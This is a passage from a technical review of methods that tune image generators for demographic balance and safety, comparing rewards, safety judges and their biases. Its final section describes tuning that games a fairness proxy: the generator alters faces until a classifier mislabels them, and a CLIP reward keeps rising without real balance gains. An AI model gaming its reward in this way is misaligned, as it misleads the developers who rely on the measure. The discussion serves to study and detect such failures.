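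On neutral prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already showed men and women almost equally often, and the improvement came from age (entropy 0.50 to 0.62) and race (0.81 to 0.89). On prompts with loaded words, racial entropy rose for all nine words, including from 0.55 to 0.96 for "trustworthy", but gender entropy fell for three words and age entropy for five. For "successful", gender entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.31, equivalent to a 92/8 split becoming about 94/6. For "aggressive", the less common gender rose from 0.5% of images to about 9%.

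The training prompts may explain the uneven results. Chen and colleagues describe the 10,000 prompts as neutral, and the generator's gender balance was already good on such prompts. Training therefore provided little signal to change the link between "success" and one gender, which appears only when the prompt uses that word. All three rewards still contributed to the overall index, which reached 0.630 with the gender reward alone, 0.591 with race alone, 0.581 with age alone and 0.677 with all three together.

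### Paying for the best image of each group

Onoda and colleagues reward a set of images for covering every group instead of counting how many images fall in each. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores each image from 0 to 1 for each of D groups. The reward for a set of k images takes the best score for each group and adds these up:

G_k = Σ_d max over the set of r_d(x)

Adding up each image's scores before taking the maximum would give every image the same total, because the scores for the different groups sum to one. Taking the maximum first means that a second clear picture of a white person adds almost nothing to the set's total, while the first clear picture of a Black person adds a lot.

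To see why this favours balance, suppose each image belongs clearly to one group, and group d appears with probability q_d. A set of k images misses the group with probability (1 − q_d)^k, so the expected reward is

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

With k = 1, the formula reduces to the sum of the q_d, which is always one, so the reward doesn't push training to change the shares, just as equal scores for single images don't. With k = 2 and two groups, it becomes 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is one group's share and 2q(1 − q) is the chance that a pair includes both groups. For any k above 1, the reward is highest when all groups are equally common.

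The reward rises fastest for rare groups. The slope for group d is k(1 − q_d)^(k−1). In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images of occupations, one classifier labels 3.4% of the people as Black and 56.6% as white. With k = 5, the slopes are 4.35 and 0.18, so a small increase in the share of Black people raises the reward about 25 times as much as the same increase in the share of white people.

Developers can give groups different weights, but the weights don't translate simply into shares. When the reward is at its maximum, w_d(1 − q_d)^(k−1) is the same for every group that appears. For a 75/25 split between two groups, the first would need three times the weight of the second with k = 2 and 81 times with k = 5. Onoda and colleagues tried unequal weights only on a synthetic problem, where a larger k also brought the shares closer to equality whatever the weights.

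### Dividing the credit

An image earns credit for a group only if removing it would lower the set's best score for that group:

credit of x_i for group d = max(0, r_d(x_i) − best score for d among the other images)

Suppose three images score 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05 for the category "Black", and a classifier would label all three people as white. Removing the first image would lower the best score from 0.30 to 0.12, so its credit is 0.18. The other two get no credit. If two images score 0.90 and 0.88 for "white", the higher-scoring one gets a credit of only 0.02.

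The generator makes 16 images per prompt, and the algorithm averages each image's credit over many smaller sets of k images. With k = 5, it compares an image with every possible choice of four others. It then subtracts a baseline, which is the average credit the other images would earn if this one were absent. An image that only repeats what others show can therefore have a negative value. The algorithm then divides each group's values by their standard deviation, so that all groups count on the same scale, and adds them up. The update is the same as in GRPO, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

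Onoda and colleagues first tested the idea without any classifier of people. They used seven colour categories, computed directly from the pixels, and measured the best score for each colour among 12 images. These scores averaged 0.236 for the original model, 0.227 after tuning with k = 1, and 0.370 with k = 7. The reward thus increases variety even when no learned classifier defines the groups.

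### Race and gender under three evaluators

For the main experiment, Onoda and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts such as "a photo of the face of a person". They then generated 16 images for each of 200 held-out occupations. CLIP supplied the reward and was also one of three evaluators. The other two, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and the face classifier FairFace, were not used in training. The next table gives the Fairness Score for five perceived-race groups, where 1 means equal shares. The four rows just before MultiMaxPO are alternatives that the researchers tested on the same occupations.

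| Method | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace | PickScore | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.446 | 0.320 | 0.516 | 0.731 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| GRPO, k = 1 | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| GRPO, count-based | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

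MultiMaxPO gave the most balanced results under all three evaluators, with no loss on the quality measures. According to FairFace's labels, the share of white people fell from 57% to 27%, and the share of Black people rose from 3.4% to 8.4%, still less than half an equal share. Performance depended on k as the theory predicts. In single runs, the FairFace score was 0.517 with k = 1, 0.683 with k = 3 and 0.773 with k = 5, and it rose no further at k = 7 or 13.

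The method also handled combinations of race and gender, which Fair-GRPO leaves out. Across ten combined groups, the FairFace score rose from 0.530 to 0.746, compared with 0.592 for the count-based reward.

Individual occupations remained much less balanced than the pooled results. After tuning, all five racial groups appeared in 19% of the 16-image batches, up from 9% for the original model. If every occupation had matched the pooled shares, about 65% of batches would have included all five. Much of the improvement in the pooled scores must therefore come from different occupations leaning towards different groups.

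The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, the second generator that Onoda and colleagues tuned.

| FLUX.1-dev, five racial groups | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.331 | 0.117 | 0.387 |
| GRPO, k = 1 | 0.299 | 0.082 | 0.364 |
| GRPO, count-based | 0.397 | 0.198 | 0.474 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.581 |

Each update on FLUX used only 32 images, compared with 256 on Stable Diffusion, which may explain the difference. Results also varied more between training runs. For the ten combined groups, MultiMaxPO beat the count-based reward by only 0.03 to 0.05, about as much as repeated runs of either method differed. The researchers' confidence intervals exclude zero, but they reflect the choice of test prompts, not the variation between runs.

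### Why counting gained less

The count-based version of GRPO uses Fair-GRPO's formula but has the same prompts, number of images, classifier scores and KL penalty as MultiMaxPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule for assigning credit. It does not test Fair-GRPO as published, which uses different classifiers, larger batches and running averages.

Onoda and colleagues explain the weaker result by what happens when a group is absent from a batch. Suppose 16 images divide among five groups as 12, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The formula assigns the empty group a very large reward, but no image receives it because none belongs to that group. An image that slightly resembles the missing group is counted only in its most likely group and receives the same reward as every other image there. MultiMaxPO would reward that image for having the highest score for the missing group, which makes similar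 images more likely in later batches.

Their own tests did not support part of this explanation. If the main problem were treating each image as a full member of one group, allowing partial membership should help. They tried two versions of the count-based approach that used the classifier's probabilities instead of a single label, and both did slightly worse than the original (FairFace scores of 0.576 and 0.557, compared with 0.578). MultiMaxPO scored 0.773.

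The order in which the methods rescale and add credit may matter more. MultiMaxPO rescales the credit for each group before adding the groups together, so even tiny differences in the score for a rare group carry full weight. The partial-membership versions add the groups first, which leaves a rare group with little influence on the total. Rescaling each group separately can't be sufficient alone, because the k = 1 version also does this and barely improved on the original model. Onoda and colleagues did not test MultiMaxPO without separate rescaling.

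Count-based credit also responds strongly to chance. When GRPO standardises the rewards within a batch of 12 men and 4 women, it gives each man an advantage of −0.58 and each woman +1.73. A batch of 9 men and 7 women, which a balanced generator would often produce, still gives −0.88 and +1.13. As the generator approaches balance, more of its updates correct random imbalances.

### When training and test prompts lean in different directions

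Rewarding a generator for demographic balance can make it less balanced on prompts outside its training set. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was almost perfectly balanced by gender across the 200 occupations, with a CLIP-based Fairness Score of 0.986. Tuning for gender balance lowered the score to 0.935 with MultiMaxPO and to 0.746 with the count-based reward.

FLUX.1-dev shows how this can happen. On a sample of the neutral training prompts, the original model generated women 91% of the time, but on the occupation prompts it generated men 65% of the time. Training therefore pushed the model towards generating more men, which was the wrong direction for occupations. The count-based reward raised the share of men on the occupation prompts to 71%, while MultiMaxPO left it at 65%. When Onoda and colleagues trained on other occupations instead, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score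 for gender from 0.705 to 0.795, and the count-based reward to 0.762.

Rewording the prompts also reduced the improvement in racial balance. On the original template, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score by 0.28. With "a professional headshot of", "a portrait of" or "a candid photo of ... at work", the gain fell to about 0.11, and MultiMaxPO's lead over the count-based reward shrank from 0.21 to between 0.06 and 0.08. The generator had partly learned to vary faces in response to particular wordings, so the training prompts need to cover the jobs, settings and phrasings that users will type.

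### Groups the generator never shows

Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO make some of the generator's existing images more likely and others less likely, so neither can create people whom the original model never draws for a prompt. They need at least an occasional example to reinforce. A group that makes up 1% of the output appears in about 15% of 16-image batches, and a group that makes up 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. When a batch has no example, MultiMaxPO can still reward images that partly resemble the group, but this doesn't help if there are none.

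The other approaches are less limited in this respect. PopAlign gets its examples by naming the group in the prompt, and many generators can depict a named group even if they never show it by default. The distributional alignment loss doesn't need examples, because the classifier's gradient indicates how to change an image of a man so that the classifier would label it as a woman. However, the label can change without a convincing change in the person, which is one reason to ask whether the measured gains are real.

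### Comparison with methods that leave the generator unchanged

Developers can also increase balance without tuning on a reward. *FairImagen* projects the prompt's embedding onto directions that carry little information about gender or race. It then adds random shifts along the demographic directions so that the people in the images do not all look androgynous. In its own tests on Stable Diffusion 3, the Fairness Score rose from 0.167 to 0.560 for gender and from 0.193 to 0.389 for race. Image quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541, and the match to the prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.771.

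Cycling through prompts that name each group gave better balance, with scores of 0.732 for gender and 0.444 for race, but the match to the prompt fell to 0.766 for gender and 0.752 for race, slightly further than with FairImagen. Someone has to write suitable prompts for every image, so the paper treats this approach as an upper bound for automatic methods.

The original model's gender score in those tests was 0.167, far below the 0.986 that Onoda and colleagues measured on a closely related model. This is probably because *FairImagen* calculates a separate score for each occupation from its 12 images, whereas Onoda and colleagues pool all occupations first, so opposite skews can cancel out. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though the formula is the same.

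When Onoda and colleagues ran FairImagen in their own setup, it raised the FairFace score for race from 0.494 to only 0.516. Weak Guidance, which changes how the prompt guides the sampling, raised it to 0.738, close to MultiMaxPO's 0.771. FairImagen and Weak Guidance both lowered PickScore and reduced the match to the prompt by about 30%. Onoda and colleagues chose the settings with the highest Fairness Score, so milder settings would probably have preserved more quality but achieved less balance.

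Tuning also did better in the other comparisons. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Chen and colleagues tested two methods that do not use reward tuning. Unified Concept Editing edits the layers that connect the prompt to the image, and Balancing Act guides sampling with a predictor of group shares. Each raised the bias index, on which higher is better, from 0.521 to about 0.58, while Fair-GRPO reached 0.677. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen and colleagues found that adding a sentence to the prompt asking for fairness reduced the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.56. Concept Algebra, the best method without tuning, reduced it to 0.47, and tuning with their own loss reduced it to 0.23 when they balanced gender alone.

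Tuning takes a modest amount of compute. One MultiMaxPO run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 19 to 23 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the tuned model generates images as quickly as the original.

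## Safety reward models and safety preference tuning

Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO are designed to improve demographic balance. Much safety work instead treats bias as one entry in a longer list of harms, alongside violence and nudity, and tunes the generator to avoid them all. Such lists draw heavily on company rules. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on recent regulations and the policies of services such as DALL-E and Midjourney. The list has three domains (fairness, toxicity and privacy), divided into 12 tasks and 44 categories.

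This list includes bias under two domains, fairness and toxicity. The fairness domain covers how often each gender, age group and race appears. The toxicity domain includes stereotyping under hate, along with racism and hate symbols. A safety model can flag a hateful stereotype in a single image, but it can't detect that groups are unevenly represented across many images.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a standard report card for fairness tests, divides the problem into more specific risks. For images, these include stereotyped clothing, posture and settings, the sexualisation of some people, and defaults such as showing professionals as white men. A test labelled "bias" may measure only one of these risks.

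### What a safety reward model returns

A safety reward model takes an image, with or without its prompt, and returns a verdict or a score. ImageGuard, which Li and colleagues trained for T2ISafety, is a vision-language model that also receives a written instruction. The instruction describes the task, defines each category of harm and sets the format of the answer. ImageGuard then labels the image safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the category. A developer can turn this into a reward by taking the probability of the answer "safe":

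r(x) = P("safe" | image x, instruction)

GRPO or DPO can then use this number like a preference score.

To assess fairness, Li and colleagues give ImageGuard a different instruction, and it returns the perceived gender, age group and race of the person shown. They count these labels over many images and report the normalised KL divergence from equal shares, which equals 1 − H, where H is normalised entropy. A value of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 means every image falls in one group.

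### ImageGuard's accuracy

Li and colleagues trained ImageGuard on about 68,000 real and generated images. Two annotators labelled each image independently, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. The main measure of accuracy is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged images that are harmful with the share of harmful images that the model flags. Nearly all the gain came from the new training images, which raised the base model's F1 from 0.551 to 0.840. Changes to the architecture and the loss added only another 0.02.

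ImageGuard's F1 was 0.93 for sexual content and 0.83 for illegal activity, but 0.62 for hate, which includes stereotyping, and 0.47 for humiliation. A generator tuned with ImageGuard as its reward would therefore get a much noisier signal about demeaning images than about sexual ones.

Across all the toxicity categories, ImageGuard scored 0.779, compared with 0.470 for GPT-4o and 0.429 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The test required models to choose the right category under Li and colleagues' definitions, which favours ImageGuard because they trained it on those definitions. ImageGuard's lead over GPT-4o was smaller (0.683 against 0.555) on *UnsafeBench* (2024), a collection of real and generated images made by others.

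The commercial models refused to label anyone's gender, age or race, so a developer who wants demographic counts needs something like ImageGuard. Its race labels are uncertain, though. Li and colleagues compared its labels with people's on images from HunyuanDiT, a generator that had supplied no training images. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84 for gender, 0.44 for age and 0.32 for race. Kappa for race may be low partly because HunyuanDiT's images were racially skewed (0.75 by ImageGuard's count). When most images fall in one group, kappa can be low even if two sets of labels usually match.

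Race was the most skewed of the three attributes in all 15 generators reported, with scores from 0.204 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.833 for PixArt-α. SDXL had the highest safety rate, the share of images from toxic prompts that ImageGuard classified as safe. Two versions of SDXL distilled to need fewer steps were less safe and more skewed by race.

### General judges on safety and bias

Developers can also use an ordinary reward model, or a general vision-language model with suitable instructions, to judge safety. In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested how well both kinds of judge assess prompt match, safety, artefacts and bias. For the first three, each test item is a prompt with a better and a worse image, and the judge should score the better one higher. To make the safety pairs, they removed the most toxic words from a prompt and generated a second image, or painted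 over the explicit part of an existing image.

Chen and colleagues tested the judges for bias with edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. The edits varied the person's age, race and gender, and in the occupational pictures also their nationality and religion. They asked each judge how likely the person shown was to do that job or study that subject. No version is better than another, so an unbiased judge should give them all the same score, and a pair counts as correct if its two scores differ by less than a set threshold.

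| Judge | Match to prompt | Safety, ties count as errors | Safety, ties left out | Artefacts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 35.3% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4V | 66.1% | 26.5% | 97.6% | 90.4% | 79.0% |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2% | 13.1% | 95.1% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.0% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 12.4% | 83.7% |
| PickScore | 58.8% | 37.2% | 42.2% | 83.8% | 31.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3% | 18.8% | 41.3% | 67.3% | 55.0% |
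| ImageReward | 50.9% | 24.9% | 38.7% | 63.5% | 40.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that vision-language models give better feedback on safety than smaller reward models, but this is true only if ties don't count. GPT-4o gave tied scores to about 65% of the safety pairs and ranked all the others correctly. PickScore rarely tied, but it ranked about half of all the pairs the wrong way round. GPT-4o's ties are much less serious for tuning because they only waste training pairs, while wrong rankings push the generator towards unsafe images. This fits the rise in sexualised images when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised PickScore.

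The bias column is harder to interpret. A judge that gave every image the same score would get 100%, so a high score can reflect insensitivity rather than fairness. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the best bias result in the benchmark but scored 50.8% on prompt match with ties excluded, which is close to chance. The bias question is also a poor fit for reward models. It asks how likely someone is to be a nurse, and the correct answer might differ by gender, whereas a reward model needs to judge whether the picture shows a nurse.

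Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the images. When Qwen-VL-Chat was given both pictures at once, it ranked 6.8% of the safety pairs correctly with the safe picture first and 60.1% with the unsafe picture first. Averaging over both orders is an easy precaution.

Chen and colleagues then used six of the judges to label training pairs, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each judge's labels with DPO, and asked people to rank the results from 1 (best) to 6. On safety, the model tuned with Gemini Ultra came first with an average rank of 1.64, and the one tuned with HPSv2.1 came last with 2.39. On bias, the model tuned with GPT-4o came first with 2.10, and the one tuned with HPSv2.1 came second with 2.21. But people saw only one image from each model for each prompt, so they could not consider who appears across many images.

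All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) presents LLaVA-Reward, a vision-language model trained to judge images. Its larger version ranked 59.2% of MJ-Bench's safety pairs correctly when ties counted as errors and 93.6% when ties were excluded, so specialised training greatly reduced the ties. The paper tests match to the prompt, artefacts and safety, but not bias. The judge in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers the same three criteria and uses UnsafeBench as its safety data. Newer benchmarks for judges include Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF, which both cover safety. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) argues that such work still hasn't critically examined whether the judges are reliable.

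### AlignGuard: pairs that differ in one harmful element

Tuning against harm needs pairs of images, but people don't have to label them if the difference between the two images is already known. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal content. A language model wrote prompts for each concept, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, of which 15,690 were for training. The image generator then made an image from each prompt.

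The loss has two parts, both in the usual DPO form:

loss = L_DPO(safe image beats unsafe image, given the unsafe prompt) + L_DPO(safe image beats unsafe image, given the safe prompt)

The first part teaches the generator to answer a harmful request with a similar but harmless scene. Alone, it would also teach the generator to ignore prompts. The second part counters this by rewarding the safe image when the prompt describes it. Without the second part, 16% of images on the test prompts were unsafe instead of 7%, and ordinary images matched their captions less well. Liu and colleagues also tried a black image as the preferred answer, which left 21% of the images unsafe.

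They trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged, for each of the seven categories, and then merged them. To merge them, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through the generator with each adapter in turn. For each neuron, they kept the weights from the adapter that most often produced the strongest response. The merged adapter left 4% to 9% of images unsafe, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all seven categories.

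For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the overall share of unsafe images fell from 51% to 7% on the method's own test prompts and from 36% to 11% on I2P, a separate set of human-written prompts. The best competing method, which erases concepts from the model, left 22% and 25% of images unsafe. Image quality and match to ordinary captions fell slightly. For SDXL, the reduction in unsafe images was similar, but quality fell further, with FID rising from 68.9 to 75.2.

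AlignGuard covers bias only through its hate and harassment categories. It uses two classifiers to identify unsafe images: Q16, which detects inappropriate content in general, and NudeNet, which detects nudity. On hate prompts, the share of images classified as unsafe fell from 49% to 6%, but both classifiers might miss an image that demeans a group without blood, nudity or some other obvious sign. The adapters were also less specialised than their names suggest. On sexual prompts, the adapter trained on hate left 11% of images unsafe, compared with 16% for the one trained on sexual content. The hate adapter may therefore have learned to avoid disturbing images in general rather than hateful content specifically.

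### LiVO: preferring the rarer group

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding an Ethical Mind*, address both bias and offensive content with LiVO, a method that trains only an extra text encoder and leaves the whole generator frozen. The encoder converts a written principle, such as "Please ensure gender equality", into numbers that are combined with those representing the prompt. A separate component uses keyword matching and ChatGPT to choose a principle that suits the prompt, or none if the prompt raises no issue. Writing the principle directly into Stable Diffusion 1.5's prompt barely reduced bias and made toxic images slightly worse, so the trained encoder contributes more than the principle's text alone.

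The training set has 86,030 samples. For nudity, blood and horror, the preferred image is an edited version without the offensive content. For bias, Wang and colleagues made equal numbers of images of each group. They labelled an image as preferred if its group makes up less than an equal share of the original generator's usual output for that prompt, and as rejected otherwise. If the generator mostly depicts doctors as men, for example, images of female doctors are preferred.

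With L for the error in predicting the noise, the loss is

max(0, γ₁ + β[L(x_w) − L_ref(x_w)]) + max(0, γ₂ + α[L_ref(x_l) − L(x_l)])

The first term falls as the model gets better than the original at reproducing the preferred image, and the second falls as it gets worse at reproducing the rejected one. At the published settings, each term reaches zero once the error has changed by 0.001, and training on that image stops. Without these limits, the CLIP score on toxic prompts fell to 7.8, compared with 24.1 for LiVO and 29.8 for the original model, so the images had little relation to their prompts.

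Bias here is the gap between the largest and smallest groups' shares, measured over 50 images per prompt. LiVO reduced the gender gap from 56 to 34 percentage points, roughly from a 78/22 split to 67/33, and the racial gap from 57 to 33. Fair Diffusion, which detects a skew and steers images towards the missing group, cut the gender gap to 3 points but the racial gap only to 50. LiVO was much more effective against offensive content. On prompts likely to produce nude images, it reduced their share from 91% to 12%.

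LiVO can correct a skew with pairs of single images because its labels, like PopAlign's, contain information about the generator's overall output. But the labels record only which groups are too rare, not by how much. The image of a woman is labelled as preferred whether men make up 55% or 95% of the original images for an occupation, so the same training may correct one occupation too much and another too little.

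### DETONATE: hateful prompts about race, gender and disability

In *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) used "bias" to mean visible hate. To build their dataset, DETONATE, they took about 25,000 hateful posts about race, gender or disability from public collections and used them as prompts. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney made ten images for each prompt. Vision-language models and two human annotators then identified hateful and non-hateful images, which gave about 100,000 pairs. The labels cover only explicit hate that a viewer could recognise without reading the prompt.

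Their tuning method, DPO-Kernels, changes DPO in three ways. It adds a term for how closely each image matches the prompt in an embedding space, and it passes the result through a kernel, a function meant to make the preference depend on similarity between examples. It also replaces the KL divergence with alternatives. In outline, the method maximises

κ(log[π_θ(x_w | c)/π_θ(x_l | c)] + γ log[sim(c, x_w)/sim(c, x_l)]) − α × (divergence on x_w − divergence on x_l)

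where each divergence compares the tuned model's denoising errors with the original model's.

The best version used the radial basis function kernel, κ(u) = exp(−u²/(2σ²)), with Rényi divergence. It lowered the toxicity score from 0.31 to 0.12 for SDXL and from 0.28 to 0.11 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO lowered the scores to 0.19 and 0.17, respectively.

The published formula does not explain this result well. That kernel is largest at u = 0 and gives the same value for u and −u, so maximising it would not teach a model to prefer the chosen image. Either the divergence term produces most of the effect or the code differs from the formula. The CLIP score also rose, from 0.325 to 0.450 on SDXL, which is surprising because the model is learning to leave out part of what its prompts describe.

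Prasad and colleagues claim that the method reduces social bias, based on an Alignment Quality Index reported separately for race, gender and disability. The index measures how far apart the network's internal activations for safe and unsafe images are. One version scored 0.79 on race. A high score means that the model represents hateful and harmless images differently, but it could still draw every doctor as a white man.

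### What a safety reward leaves unchanged

Safety tuning can remove demeaning images without changing who appears in the rest. Suppose group g makes up a share p_g of the original images for some prompt, and the reward model considers a fraction u_g of them unsafe. If strong tuning removes those images and changes nothing else, the group's new share is

p_g (1 − u_g) / Σ_k p_k (1 − u_k)

Removing unsafe images leaves each group's share of the output unchanged if the same fraction of every group's images is unsafe. A generator that shows women as 6% of its doctors would still do so. If a larger fraction of the women's images is unsafe, removing unsafe images makes the skew worse. For example, removing 40% of the women's images and 5% of the men's would reduce women's share from 6% to 3.9%.

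The T2ISafety results show that a model's safety is a poor guide to its demographic balance. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and SDXL-Lightning had almost the same safety rate on toxic prompts, 0.600 and 0.617, but their racial skews were 0.204 and 0.765. Li and colleagues also tested methods that erase unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The best one raised the safety rate for hate from 0.543 to 0.802, but the tests used only the toxic prompts, so its effect on balance is unknown. The effects of AlignGuard and DPO-Kernels on balance are also unknown, because their main experiments did not count who appears in images generated from neutral prompts.

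A developer could combine the two aims by using ImageGuard's demographic labels to compute a reward for a whole batch and its safety verdicts to compute a reward for each image. Fair-GRPO already computes a batch reward from demographic labels, but with other classifiers. Li and colleagues used ImageGuard only for evaluation.

### Safety classifiers make more mistakes about women

The formula above also applies when the reward model is wrong. If the model flags harmless pictures of one group more often than those of other groups, tuning will remove those harmless pictures too.

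Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three widely used not-safe-for-work (NSFW) image classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes about people with lighter skin and younger people, so the errors are not limited to groups that image generators tend to leave out. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three classifiers also had significantly higher false-positive rates for artistic nudes of women than for those of men.

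In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), women accounted for 35.0% of the original images but 51.6% of those that Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker labelled unsafe, so they were flagged at about twice the rate of everyone else. Some of that gap may exist because the generator really does produce more sexual pictures of some women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms, which could have this effect. Flag rates alone can't distinguish a biased classifier from a biased generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring bare skin as well as using a classifier.

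Judges built on vision-language models may be biased too. *MMDT* (2025) tested eight image-to-text models and found stronger bias by gender than by race or age. However, it did not test them as safety rewards, and neither it nor the audits tuned a generator on a classifier to see how the people in its images changed.

### The effects of over-suppression

A modest difference in error rates has a small effect on a group's overall share. If a classifier wrongly flagged 20% of harmless images of women and 5% of those of men, an even split would become about 46% women and 54% men. The effect on particular prompts could be much larger. For "a swimmer", where many correct images show bare skin, a classifier might flag 80% of the women and 20% of the men. Women would fall from half of the swimmers to a fifth, and the remaining women would be those wearing the most clothing.

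Tuning on the probability of "safe" can change who appears in images even when the classifier flags nobody. Suppose harmless pictures of men score 0.95 on average and those of women 0.90, both far above any reasonable threshold. With β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds of showing a man by exp(0.05/0.05), or about 2.7, which turns an even split into 73/27. An audit that counts only wrong flags would miss this. Rounding every score above the threshold to 1 would remove the incentive to favour men, but it would also make the signal coarser.

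Stricter judges make over-suppression more likely. In one comparison in UnsafeBench, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of unsafe images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for a filter if a person reviews what it blocks, but using the same judge as a reward would steer a generator away from many harmless images.

Preference pairs can also suppress a group by favouring images that leave it out. An image made from a hateful post about disabled people may avoid being hateful only because it shows no disabled person. If such images often win in DETONATE's pairs, the generator will learn to leave disabled people out when a prompt mentions them. AlignGuard has a similar weakness if the language model deletes a group's name along with the insult. Neither paper reports how often the preferred image still shows the group.

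A direct test would use harmless prompts that name a group, such as "a disabled woman at work", and count how often the generator depicts that group before and after tuning. PopAlign passed such a test for gender and race. Liu and colleagues instead checked AlignGuard on 3,000 ordinary captions, where a large loss for people mentioned in few captions could barely change the average.

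## When the fairness measure is itself over-optimised

A balance reward depends on the labels a classifier gives to generated images, so, like a preference score, it is a proxy. Tuning can raise it without making the output fairer. This can happen when the labels are wrong, or when they are all correct but the reward covers the wrong prompts or averages over the wrong images.

### Labels that change while the people stay the same

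Suppose t_i is the share of images that people would say show group i, and e_ij is the fraction of those images that the classifier labels as group j. The measured share of group j is then

m_j = Σ_i t_i × e_ij

A reward for demographic balance depends only on the share of images that a classifier assigns to each group. Training can even out these shares by changing who appears in the images, or by altering faces until the classifier mislabels them.

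Classifier errors can also distort the fairness measure when they stay constant. When Onoda and colleagues tested the CLIP classifier behind MultiMaxPO's reward on labelled photographs, it classified 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. If a generator produced only White and Latino people and CLIP made no other errors, the measured shares would be equal when about 87% of the people were White.

Shen and colleagues found that tuning can also create new errors. They applied their fairness loss to different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Tuning the text encoder cut the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.23, and tuning the U-Net, the network that removes the noise, cut it to 0.22. But the U-Net version sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. Its images also stayed closer to the original model's, with a CLIP similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.77 for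 the text-encoder version. This would be expected if some labels changed because of fine detail rather than because the image showed a different person.

Shen and colleagues measured these gaps with classifiers they had trained separately for evaluation, so using a second classifier did not expose the fault. Tuning both parts of the model gave the smallest gap (0.17), so anyone choosing by the score alone would have picked that option. Shen and colleagues recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt instead. They show examples of the mislabelled faces but do not count them, so it is unclear how much of the measured improvement was false.

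Shen and colleagues' loss passes the classifier's gradient into the generator, which makes such errors easy to find. Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO use only the classifier's outputs, which should make the errors harder to find. However, both methods tune the denoising network, where Shen and colleagues saw the problem.

### The set-size test in MultiMaxPO

MultiMaxPO rewards sets of k images for covering every group, and Onoda and colleagues varied k. Training used only the CLIP scores. The table gives the Fairness Score for five perceived-race groups.

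| Set size k | FairFace | Qwen2.5-VL | CLIP (the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.275 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.642 | 0.664 |
| 7 | 0.759 | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| 13 | 0.759 | 0.629 | 0.703 |

Up to k = 5, all three scores rose together, so most of the gain does not depend on CLIP's particular errors. Beyond that, the CLIP score rose by another 0.04 while the other two fell by about 0.01. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs at k = 5 had a standard deviation of about 0.015, so these declines may be noise. Even so, the other two scores showed no improvement in balance to match the higher CLIP score, which is a mild form of over-optimisation. A likely reason is that an image in a larger set has to outscore more images on CLIP's measure for a group, which favours images with extreme scores.

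Onoda and colleagues set k to the number of groups, D, which is the smallest set size that can include every group. In theory, equal shares are the best solution for any k above 1, but larger sets give rare groups more chances to be rewarded. In a simulation with nine groups, the rarest group's share was 0.4% with k = 3, 9.4% with k = 8 and 11.0% with k = 9, almost exactly an equal share. Choosing the k with the highest reward would have meant k = 13 and a reported CLIP score of 0.703, but no improvement when measured with FairFace.

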